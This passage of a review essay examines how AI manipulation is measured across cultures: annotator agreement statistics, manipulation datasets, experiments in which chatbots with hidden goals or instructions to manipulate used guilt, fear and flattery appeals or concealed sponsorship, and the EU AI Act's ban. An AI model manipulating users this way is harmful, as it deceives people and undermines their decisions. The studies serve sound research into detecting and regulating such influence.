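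| Dialogue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

They agree on eight dialogues, so their observed agreement is 0.8. Each of them says yes 60% of the time. If they had scattered their answers at random, both would have said yes to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the dialogues and no to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

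κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If Ana and Ben had each said yes to nine dialogues and no to one, but not the same one, they would still have agreed on eight. But the agreement expected by chance would have been 0.82, so kappa would have fallen to −0.11. Two countries' kappas are therefore hard to compare if one country's dialogues contain much more manipulation than the other's.

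Kappa also doesn't show why people disagree. Ben may have misread dialogue 6, or he may think that the mother in it is entitled to make her son feel guilty. And a high kappa within every country wouldn't show that people in different countries agree. If everyone in Ana's town answered as she does and everyone in Ben's answered as he does, kappa would be 1 within each town and 0.58 between them.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more annotators, corrected for chance. For MentalManip it was 0.596, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. This value matches the counts of unanimous and divided dialogues, which imply that any two annotators of the same dialogue agreed about 82% of the time, compared with 55% expected by chance.

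Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, report lower agreement, at 0.429. Five college students labelled 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, and the majority's answer became the label. The students found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to recognise but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Denial is understandably hard to label, because it is only manipulative if the speaker did what they deny, which a transcript may not show. An annotator who regards scheming as part of *Survivor* may also excuse a lie that another would call manipulation. The gap between 0.429 and 0.596 doesn't show that one group of students was less careful, because the conversations in the two datasets differed so much.

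Both teams trained their annotators before labelling began, and Khanna and colleagues used examples to explain what counts as manipulation. Kappa therefore partly measures how well the students learned to use the term as the researchers do. If one team gave the same training in ten countries, the ten groups of annotators would probably agree with each other more than untrained people in those countries would.

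Even a unanimous label may depend on whether people read or hear the dialogue. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, used synthetic voices to turn some of the dialogues with unanimous labels in MentalManip into audio. People who labelled a sample of the recordings agreed less than annotators had about the text.

### Excluding annotators who disagree

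Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, took 5,000 dialogues from web videos because they wanted more realistic material than film scripts. To qualify, labellers first had to label 100 dialogues on which MentalManip's labellers had all agreed, and match the existing labels at least 85% of the time. The twelve people who passed were born in Malaysia, China and Australia, among other places, but the test admitted only people who judged clear cases much as Wang's students did.

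A test like this excludes careless people, but it can also exclude careful people who disagree with the labels. About 69% of the unanimous dialogues are manipulative, so a candidate who answered yes to everything would probably fail. Now suppose 20 of the 100 test dialogues contain appeals to family duty that Wang's students called manipulative. A candidate who considers all 20 appeals fair, and agrees with the other 80 labels, scores 80% and fails, as does one who makes 20 random mistakes. The researcher can't tell the two apart from their scores, and the first candidate's disagreement never enters the data.

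Gao and colleagues also removed disagreement at two later stages. They chose 9,401 dialogues for annotation and kept 5,000 after dropping labels they considered low-quality. The three annotators still disagreed on about a third of these, with a kappa of 0.52, and the tests of detection software used only the 3,355 on which all three agreed. These choices make sense for producing clean training data, but the remaining agreement is not evidence that people born in different countries share a concept of manipulation.

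A researcher interested in culture could instead screen candidates on comprehension, for example by asking what each speaker wants from the other. She could also publish the answers of those who failed, because it would be useful to know whether candidates from one country had failed mostly on questions about guilt and family duty.

### Manipulation in four languages

*CultureManip* (2025), a preprint, applies MentalManip's list of techniques to film subtitles in English, Spanish, Chinese and Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. In each language, two annotators and GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, labelled 100 conversations. The preprint reports agreement between people and the model of 48% in English, 41% in Spanish, 28% in Chinese and 20% in Tagalog.

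The 20% can't be the model's average agreement with the two Tagalog annotators if all three labelled every conversation yes or no. The annotators disagreed with each other on 63 of the 100 conversations, and on each of those the model must have agreed with one of them, so its average agreement with the two must be at least about 32%. The 20% is most likely the share of conversations on which all three gave the same answer. The last column below assumes this and shows how often the model matched the annotators when they agreed with each other.

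| Language | Both people agree | Both people and the model agree | Model agrees, when both people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62% | 48% | 77% |
| Spanish | 76% | 41% | 54% |
| Chinese | 50% | 28% | 56% |
| Tagalog | 37% | 20% | 54% |

On this reading, the model did better in English than in the other three languages, where its results were about equal. The steady decline from English to Tagalog disappears, and much of the drop to 20% comes from disagreement between the two people.

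GPT-3.5 Turbo may have done worse outside English because it learned mostly from English text. Both Spanish annotators said the manipulation was easy to see because the dialogues were full of insults and harsh language, yet the model agreed with them only about half the time. *CultureManip* instead attributes this partly to indirect communication in Spanish-speaking cultures, which fits badly with what the annotators said.

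Poor translation could also be responsible. The subtitles come from OPUS, a multilingual collection of parallel texts, and the preprint doesn't state which were translations or whether the four sets contain the same conversations. At least some of the Tagalog must have been translated, because one annotator complained that it "was not translated well". In a conference abstract, Xiong describes all the annotators as native speakers, but the preprint attributes mistakes to limited fluency in some languages.

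*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) has a design that could help separate these two explanations. It compares how well models detect depression and suicidal thoughts in data originally written in six languages, including Bengali and Thai, and in machine-translated versions of the same data. A model that does well on the originals but poorly on the translations probably has a translation problem, while one that does poorly on both is probably weak at the language or the task.

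Without such a comparison, it's hard to tell why judgements are less accurate in one language than in another. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) describes a way to produce dialogues in other languages by changing the nationality and language of fictional patients written for English. Judgements of how depressed the patients were became less accurate in Bengali and Hindi, and the study concludes that the dialogues had lost clinical detail. That may well be true, but a judge who reads those languages less well than English would produce the same decline.

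*CultureManip* can't show whether Filipinos have a different idea of manipulation from Americans, because its two Tagalog annotators disagreed with each other. One found little manipulation, wondered about being "too selective", and thought that the other was picking lines that weren't really manipulative. They may simply have had different thresholds. If one had labelled 10 conversations manipulative and the other 70, chance alone would have produced 34% agreement, close to the 37% observed. The preprint suggests that Filipino norms of harmony and saving face make manipulation harder to notice. This is possible, but two annotators are too few to distinguish the effect of national norms from that of personal habits.

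To test for a cultural difference, researchers could have, say, 20 people in each country label the same conversations, with bilingual readers checking the translations. Some conversations should be written in Tagalog first and others in English, so that translation errors don't always affect the same group. If Filipinos mostly agreed with one another and differed from Americans on the same conversations, the likely explanation would be a difference in norms.

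No dataset seems to have done this yet. *CogManip* (2026), which tests language models for 15 manipulation strategies, leaves wider coverage of languages and cultures to future work. Gemelli, Caselli and Zanchi (2026) designed the corpus in *Beyond Fake News Detection* around how audiences interpret news. It covers English, Farsi, Italian and Russian, but it contains articles and no conversations. *Hidden Persuasion* (2025) describes more than 9,500 Telegram posts in Ukrainian and Russian, labelled with ten manipulation techniques. These posts come from the channels themselves, but comparing the two languages would partly mean comparing what different channels publish about the war.

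### Keeping every label

A majority vote can turn a local norm into a dataset's label. If three of five annotators come from a town where appealing to family guilt is considered fair and two from a town where it isn't, the label will always reflect the first town's norm. Publishing every annotator's answer avoids this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for software that learns from disagreement, uses "soft" labels as well as the usual "hard" ones. If two of five annotators say yes, the hard label is no but the soft label is 40% yes. One of its datasets contains 94,342 judgements of irony in nine languages, with each annotator's age, gender and nationality. Researchers could collect judgements of manipulation in the same way.

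*IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Its dataset has 1,021 Polish texts about influence on teenagers, which a language model wrote and people edited. Five kinds of annotator judged each text: a teenager (aged 18 or 19), a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert. The researchers published all 5,100 sets of answers, along with majority labels for the techniques.

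In one text, a mother tells her son Kuba not to wear ripped jeans to school, because their family has always cared about appearance. A teenage annotator thought giving in could significantly harm Kuba's self-esteem. A communication expert rated the consequences as moderate and pointed out that Kuba used a technique of his own when he answered that everyone wears such jeans.

Across the dataset, kappa was 0.414 for how clearly influence was present but only 0.143 for how serious the consequences of yielding would be. Both figures give more weight to larger disagreements, so they aren't comparable with MentalManip's. Agreement on whether the person had given in was much higher, at 0.914, though annotators often found this too hard to judge, and the figure excludes those answers. These Polish annotators agreed fairly well about what happened but disagreed about how much it mattered. If a survey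 had found the same disagreement between two countries, researchers might have attributed it to culture.

Other researchers can use the published labels to check whether parents differ from teenagers as a group or whether the differences are only between individuals. With only five people in each group, they can't conclude much about Polish parents in general. Szczęsny and colleagues also had each annotator label 30 texts a second time. This gives a baseline for disagreement, because people who often contradict themselves will also contradict others, whatever their culture. The English version of the dataset is a machine translation, so it can't show how English speakers would judge the texts.

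Keeping every label is mainly a problem for people who need a single score, because they have to choose how to combine the labels. Suppose five annotators each read 100 conversations from each of two chatbots. All five call the same 40 of the first chatbot's conversations manipulative and the other 60 fine. Two of the five call all of the second chatbot's conversations manipulative, and the other three call none of them manipulative. Averaging the annotators' labels gives both chatbots a manipulation rate of 40%, while a majority vote gives the first 40% and the second 0%.

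A company choosing between the two chatbots, or a regulator setting a limit, needs a rule for turning the answers into one number. A majority rule suits someone who wants to avoid false accusations, while a rule that flags any conversation that two people object to protects minorities better. Researchers can publish every label and still apply such a rule, as long as they choose it before they see which chatbot it favours.

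## Controlled experiments on AI influence in more than one country

Readers may label a conversation manipulative even if it didn't change anyone's mind. To test whether a chatbot changes people's minds, researchers have to let some people talk to it and compare them with people who don't. Akbulut and colleagues did this with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 3,590 people in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India, and ran three studies in each country, one each on public policy, finance and health.

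If Indians react differently from Britons in such an experiment, there are at least three possible reasons. The chatbot may influence Indians more or less strongly, the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the chatbot, or the studies may differ. None of these would show that Indians have a different concept of manipulation.

### Cues and outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can harm people. Process harm is damage to someone's ability to deliberate, and they think manipulation always involves it, even when it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. If the chatbot that talked a woman out of a job abroad manipulated her, it did her process harm, but it did her outcome harm only if she is worse off for staying home.

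To measure process harm, they count how often the model uses any of eight manipulative cues. They chose these, with advice from outside experts, from work that Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues published in 2024:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- othering and maligning, such as blaming an out-group unfairly;
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user;
- raising doubts about the user's own perception;
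- false promises;
- pressure to conform to other people's norms;
- false urgency or scarcity.

The chatbot's advice to the woman counts as an appeal to guilt no matter who paid for it. If the chatbot added that good daughters stay near their parents, it would also be using pressure to conform.

Some of the other cues are harder to apply without local norms. An appeal to fear has to stimulate "excessive" negative emotions to qualify, and blame counts as scapegoating only if it is unfair. A reader has to know how much fear a danger deserves, or who is at fault, before labelling these cues.

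Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. To measure outcomes, they asked participants for their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after giving them a chance to learn more.

- **Told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- **Hidden goal only.** The model had a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues. Its instructions also told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
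- **Cards.** Participants didn't talk to a model. They turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.

People who had disagreed with the goal counted as changing sides if their answer crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were neutral or already agreed counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the top, for example from 60 to 80.

Participants then had two chances to act on their opinion, first at no cost, such as by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and then with money from a bonus. In the policy studies they could donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign, in the finance studies they could invest a bonus, and in the health studies they could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaigns, funds and supplements, and explained this afterwards.

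These measures track influence more than harm, since participants aren't harmed by coming to support a national minimum wage. Akbulut and colleagues accept this limit because causing participants real harm would be unethical. The limit also makes the measures easier to use in several countries, because researchers don't have to decide which policies or supplements are good for people.

### More cues but similar effects

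In the policy studies, a second language model checked the conversations for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common. A company that gives a chatbot only a sales target could therefore find that it sometimes tries to make users feel guilty.

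The table shows some outcomes for all three countries combined. The percentages for changing sides include only people who initially opposed the goal.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
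| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy studies, Gemini used cues in over three times as many responses when instructed to manipulate, but it wasn't significantly more effective. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure propensity and efficacy separately. A regulator would need to count both a chatbot's guilt appeals and the people it swayed, because either count would be a poor guide to the other.

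People changed slightly less in the direction the model was pushing after conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear, and more after conversations that contained othering or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. The model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that guilt backfires. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance.

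Comparing the model with the cards makes its influence look smaller than it was, because the cards were also meant to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults changed their political views 41% to 52% more after a conversation with a model than after reading a static message written by one, so the static message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. Cards may also be more persuasive in some settings than in others. In the health studies, they were user reviews and worked unusually well, which may be one reason Gemini did poorly by comparison. If reviews are more persuasive in one country than another, the model will appear weaker there even if its conversations are just as persuasive.

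### What the differences between countries show

All four outcomes differed between at least two of the countries in each domain (policy, finance and health). India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. According to the main text, 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference, but four outcomes in three domains allow only 12 comparisons. The appendix lists 12, of which 7 were not significant. British and American participants differed on all three decisions that involved money.

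Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude from this that results from one place may not hold in another, but the comparisons don't show that AI influences Indians more or less than other people. The tests combined the arms of each study, apparently including the people who only read cards, since the chart covers "all conditions". They therefore compare how often people in each country did something, whether or not a model had tried to influence them.

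Suppose 30% of people in country A donate after reading cards and 34% after talking to either version of the model, while the figures in country B are 10% and 20%. The model raised donations by 10 percentage points in B but only 4 in A. People in A would still look easier to influence if we compared overall donation rates, which are 33% in A and 17% in B when the three arms are the same size.

Something like this probably affected the real results. The model had no significant effect on decisions to donate in the policy studies or to try supplements in the health studies. Yet India and the UK differed most clearly on these decisions in each domain. A model that barely changed the overall rates is unlikely to have caused such large gaps. More likely, people in the two countries differ in how willing they are to give to campaigns or try supplements, whoever suggests it.

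The questions also varied by country. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers. Americans discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid and police use of facial recognition, and Britons discussed private school taxes, high-speed rail and facial recognition. People may have firmer opinions about farm subsidies than about high-speed rail. In the finance studies, the riskier fund could gain or lose 30% in a year in the Indian version and 25% in the British and American versions. The size of the bonus is also uncertain, because the amount that Indians could invest is ₹180 in the main text and ₹60 in the appendix.

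Using different questions was reasonable because few people in India have a view on British railways, so an identical question would have been less realistic and perhaps less comparable. But it means researchers can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the populations or the topics. The health studies are more informative because the supplements seem to have been the same everywhere, and Indian participants still differed from both British and American ones on all four outcomes. Those differences probably came from the participants or their circumstances, though the cause could be their income or their attitude to supplements.

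In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act on them. The way people use a scale may explain this odd result too. If many Indian participants avoid the ends of a scale, someone who starts at 60 may never reach the 80 she needs to count as strengthening her belief. She can still count as changing sides, which requires only crossing 50. This fits the finding that India differed least from the other countries on changing sides, the only outcome on which some of its comparisons were not significant. Akbulut and colleagues could check this explanation by counting how many people in each country ever gave an answer above 80 or below 20.

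The experiment wasn't designed to test whether people in the three countries share a concept of manipulation. The researchers fixed the list of cues in advance and didn't ask participants in the follow-up questionnaire whether they felt manipulated. The closest question was whether the chatbot had been balanced and objective. In the policy studies, participants rated it 3.50 out of 5 on average when it had instructions to manipulate and 3.70 when it had only a hidden goal, so on the whole they barely noticed the difference. Comparing those ratings by country could show whether some populations are better at noticing bias, although people can notice bias without thinking it manipulative.

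### How well the AI judge recognised the cues

The cue counts depend on the accuracy of the model used as a judge. Akbulut and colleagues first tested this judge on clear examples that two to five academic experts had labelled, and it was right 94.8% of the time. They then tested it on harder examples, using up to 100 responses per cue from those an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people without special expertise labelled each response using written definitions, and the judge agreed with them only 57.3% of the time.

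Experts then labelled a small number of the hard examples. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has learned a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues. This interpretation seems generous to the judge, because 0.15 is close to chance.

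The judge may still be useful despite these figures, because the hard examples were meant to be difficult and a lopsided mix of examples can lower alpha, as it does kappa. But experts and laypeople sorted the difficult cases differently even without a comparison between cultures, which shows how little disagreement a written definition resolves.

The judge's errors distort comparisons between countries more if they are more common in one country. One of the Indian cards argues that middlemen illegally divert cheap fertiliser meant for farmers. If Gemini makes the same argument, it might be accurately describing corruption or scapegoating a group, and telling which requires some knowledge of Indian farming. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses in British conversations and 6% in Indian ones. That three-point gap is large compared with the 8.8% of responses that contained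 cues when the model had only a hidden goal, and it would make the same model look more manipulative in India. Akbulut and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy separately for each country.

### Voters and students in Poland

Other experiments find different effects in different countries. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin and colleagues had voters talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, over 2,000 American adults took part in the first experiment and rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the conversations moved Americans by roughly two to four points. AEI, an American think tank, reports that voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points.

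Differences between the elections may explain this gap better than culture does. Culture is a weak explanation because Canadians have more in common with Americans than with Poles in language, media and most cultural habits, yet the Canadian effect resembled the Polish one. By 2024 most Americans had heard a great deal about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. Akbulut and colleagues note that Lin's chatbots persuaded voters mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence, which also makes the results more relevant to rational persuasion than to manipulation.

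An older experiment in Poland and the United States is more useful for studying particular cues. In a study published in 1999, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked Polish and American students whether they would take part in an unpaid survey. Some students first considered how often they had agreed to such requests, and others considered how often their peers had. Both kinds of information influenced students in both countries, but their own history mattered more to the Americans and their peers' history mattered more to the Poles. This difference came mainly from how individualist or collectivist each student was, and less from their country.

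Given these results, a chatbot that used pressure to conform might work better on Poles than on Americans. But it would probably work better on a collectivist American than on an individualist Pole. The students in Cialdini's study answered long before chatbots existed and were agreeing to a harmless request, so the effect sizes may not carry over to chatbots.

### When researchers decide what is harmful

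Akbulut and colleagues avoided judging which outcomes were bad for their participants. In contrast, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, the experiment with 233 people, gave participants invented financial or emotional problems, each with one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents: a neutral one, one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one with the same kind of aim plus a set of manipulation strategies.

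For the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the neutral agent, 42.3% after talking to the agent with a hidden aim, and 41.5% when that agent also had manipulative strategies. For the financial problems, they switched in about 60% of cases after talking to either manipulative agent, compared with 28.3% (in the paper's results) or 35.8% (in its abstract) after talking to the neutral agent. The difference is large either way. As in Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, the hidden aim accounted for most of the increase, and adding manipulative strategies made little difference.

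The financial problems might work in most countries, since few people anywhere benefit from buying a product that doesn't exist. The emotional problems depend more on local norms. Their harmful options were disengagement, venting and self-blame, and the best option was to tackle the problem actively. If a man lets a quarrel with his father drop to keep the peace at home, the scoring might count this as disengagement, while his relatives consider it mature. If participants in his country chose such options more often after talking to a manipulative agent, the researchers would record more harm than his relatives would.

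The agent with strategies also behaved in ways that a list of cues could miss. In emotional conversations, 45.8% of its responses tried to make the user feel good, and only 5.1% were guilt trips. Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues include neither flattery nor charm. Leaving out pleasant remarks may have been right, since most are harmless, but a tool that looks only for guilt and fear would detect little manipulation by an agent that flatters people into bad decisions.

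### Hidden influence that hardly changes anyone's mind

Many definitions of manipulation require covertness, and people often assume that hidden influence is also the most powerful kind. Kalla (2026) tested this assumption in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

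Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The effect of an open conversation may fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. If it faded at the same rate among Kalla's participants, the open conversation would still have had about four times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion after a month.

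Someone who defines manipulation as covert influence can reasonably reply that a definition has to identify which influence is manipulation, whether or not it works, just as a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it. On Susser and colleagues' definition, the stealthy chatbot probably manipulated people if it exploited some weakness in how they decide, and the open one didn't. But Kalla's result is a problem for anyone who uses the definition to predict danger. The stealthy chatbot moved attitudes less than a tenth as much as the open one, so a regulator who banned only hidden persuasion would have allowed the more persuasive version.

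The experiment also doesn't show that hiding an aim makes influence weaker, because the two chatbots differed in more than secrecy. People may rarely have raised the policy in eight weeks of ordinary use, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers have to keep the conversation the same and vary only what people know about it. *Just the Facts* (2026) did this with conversations about conspiracy theories. When participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by 9.1 points, which wasn't detectably less than when they didn't know. However, the estimates don't rule out that the warning made the drop up to six points smaller.

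Warnings didn't help much with advertising either. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly made a fifth of the books in a catalogue sponsored products. They then had 2,012 people choose a book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. Labelling the sponsored books didn't significantly reduce the chatbots' influence. When the chatbots were told to conceal their intent, participants detected it less than 10% of the time.

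Disclosure made little difference in both experiments, but the implications differ. The AI in *Just the Facts* lost much of its influence when it had to argue without evidence, so people were probably responding to good reasons, and knowing the speaker's aim doesn't make those reasons any worse. A reader who chooses a sponsored book may have no such reasons. If she is steered even though she knows about the sponsorship, knowing hasn't given her the control that Susser and colleagues expect it to.

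Disclosure may work better in other circumstances. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gave some participants a general warning before exposing them to a model's attempts at persuasion, and found that the warning offered some protection. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people talked to chatbots, some of which secretly adapted to their bodily signals. The adaptation raised the chatbots' perceived persuasiveness by 1.42 points before the researchers revealed it, but by only 0.33 points afterwards. The sample was tiny, and the researchers always revealed the adaptation partway through, so the effect may have shrunk just because people grew tired of the chatbots.

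This is a reason for studies across countries to measure the effect of secrecy rather than assume it. A label may surprise people who had trusted the app but add little for people who assume that every free app has a sponsor. Kalla's result also suggests that laboratory experiments can miss much of what differs between countries. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the model, but outside the laboratory, people choose what to discuss. If young women in one country often ask chatbots about family duties and those in another ask only about homework, a chatbot that plays on guilt will affect the first country more, even if any single conversation would have the same effect in both.

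### Separating susceptibility from concept

A better experiment would measure how a chatbot influences people in each country and, separately, what people there think of the same conversations. The woman's decision about a job abroad is too important to experiment with, but researchers could study a smaller decision of the same kind. For example, they could give participants a bonus worth an hour's local wages, which they could keep or spend on a gift for a parent or another older relative. A chatbot sponsored by a gift company would advise them.

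The researchers would randomly assign participants in each country to one of three conversations:

1. The chatbot describes the gifts without any appeal to guilt and doesn't mention the sponsor.
2. It also reminds the participant of what she owes her relative, again without mentioning the sponsor.
3. It makes the same appeal to guilt but discloses the sponsor at the start.

The difference between the first two groups shows the effect of guilt, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of disclosure. The researchers would then compare these effects between countries, rather than the number of people who bought gifts. That way, a country wouldn't look more susceptible just because people there often buy gifts for their parents anyway.

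Other people in each country would then read the same sample of conversations, half from each country, in checked translations, and say which were manipulative. These readers shouldn't have talked to the chatbot, since that might have changed their standards. They would also judge separate features of each conversation, such as secrecy and whether guilt was appropriate.

Suppose the results were as follows.

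| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the gift without a guilt appeal | 20% | 40% |
| Bought the gift after a guilt appeal | 35% | 55% |
| Readers who called the guilt appeal manipulative | 60% | 25% |

More people in B bought the gift, but guilt raised purchases by 15 points in both countries, so people in A and B were equally susceptible to it. They differed in what they called manipulative. If the readers in B also thought the guilt was fitting and those in A didn't, the two groups might share a definition like Noggle's but apply different norms about family. If they disagreed only about the label, the cause would more likely be a difference in concept or translation.

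The opposite result is also possible. Guilt appeals might add 15 points in A and nothing in B, while 60% of readers in both countries call them manipulative. A company could then truthfully say that its chatbot's guilt appeals don't affect customers in B, but it couldn't say that people there don't mind them.

Such an experiment needs many participants, because a difference between two effects is harder to detect than either effect alone. If about 30% of people buy the gift, researchers need roughly 660 people in each of the four groups (two conversations in two countries) to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the effects of guilt. To detect a 5-point difference, they need about 2,600 per group, or over 10,000 in total. Akbulut and colleagues had about that many participants, but divided them among three countries, three domains and three arms, which left fewer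 than 500 in each group.

Before the conversation, participants should also say how strongly they believe adult children owe their parents gifts or company. Researchers could then check whether guilt works better on people who accept this duty, whichever country they live in. Cialdini's results suggest that these personal differences would explain much of any gap between A and B.

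## How laws and company policies define manipulation

Governments already forbid some kinds of influence by law, and these laws are some evidence of what people in different places would agree to call manipulation. The evidence is indirect because people may disagree with the officials who wrote their laws, as Sen argued about governments that claimed to speak for Asia.

Drafters also borrow wording from one another. California and Colorado privacy laws define a "dark pattern" as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice" (quoted in Trzaskowski, 2024, *Manipulation by design*). India's 2023 guidelines on dark patterns and the preamble to the EU's AI Act use nearly the same words. The shared wording doesn't show that officials in India, the EU and California would object to the same interfaces.

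### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) break the ban into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
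3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to those people or to others.

The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those designed or objectively aimed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. This raises the circularity problem again, because many accounts of autonomy refer to manipulation. *Preserving Consumer Autonomy through European Union Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* notes that autonomy is central to EU consumer and data protection law but seems to lack a proper definition there. In practice, officials will probably rely on the Commission's examples, such as background sounds that make users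 anxious or messages that use personal data to exploit a person's weaknesses.

The ban also covers techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist", according to Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The ban is therefore broader than Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires manipulation to be hidden. A user who knows that her companion app is using her loneliness to influence her could still be a victim of manipulation under the Act.

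Nobody has to intend the manipulation either, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because users rate them highly. It exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken proper precautions. This standard is close to the "as if" intent that Carroll and colleagues proposed, which also separates systematic behaviour from accidents.

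The condition about harm narrows the ban the most. Authorities have to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Act doesn't prohibit this, because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. A system can therefore use manipulative techniques legally, so the Act as a whole doesn't define manipulation as wrong.

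But someone has to decide what is good for the user. Few people would object to a chatbot that helped smokers quit. If it used the same techniques to make people pray more often or marry earlier, officials in different countries might disagree about whether it had harmed anyone.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same harm condition but doesn't require that the system impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission includes people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities in the social or economic category, and says that temporary unemployment or migration status may also count. It leaves out loneliness because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting a lonely person may still break the first ban.

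Breaking either ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so high. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action and that responsibility was split among many national bodies. The Commission's interpretation may not be final, since its guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices*.

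### The dispute over "subliminal techniques"

The Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, without defining them. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) starts with the narrow definition common in psychology, that a technique is subliminal if the person is unaware of the stimulus itself. For example, a sound too quiet for a truck driver to notice might keep him driving longer than is safe.

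They give several reasons to reject this meaning. The effects of such stimuli, if they exist, are weak and brief. The same sound may be subliminal for a tired driver and audible to an alert one. Most importantly, the narrow meaning leaves out the practices that worry people most. Uber, for instance, has encouraged drivers to keep working with messages like "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings". Drivers can read the message but may not realise that it makes logging off feel like a loss.

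Bermúdez and colleagues therefore propose a broad definition. An influence technique is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of at least one of three things:

- the attempt to influence them;
- how the influence works;
- its effects on their decisions, or on how they form values and beliefs.

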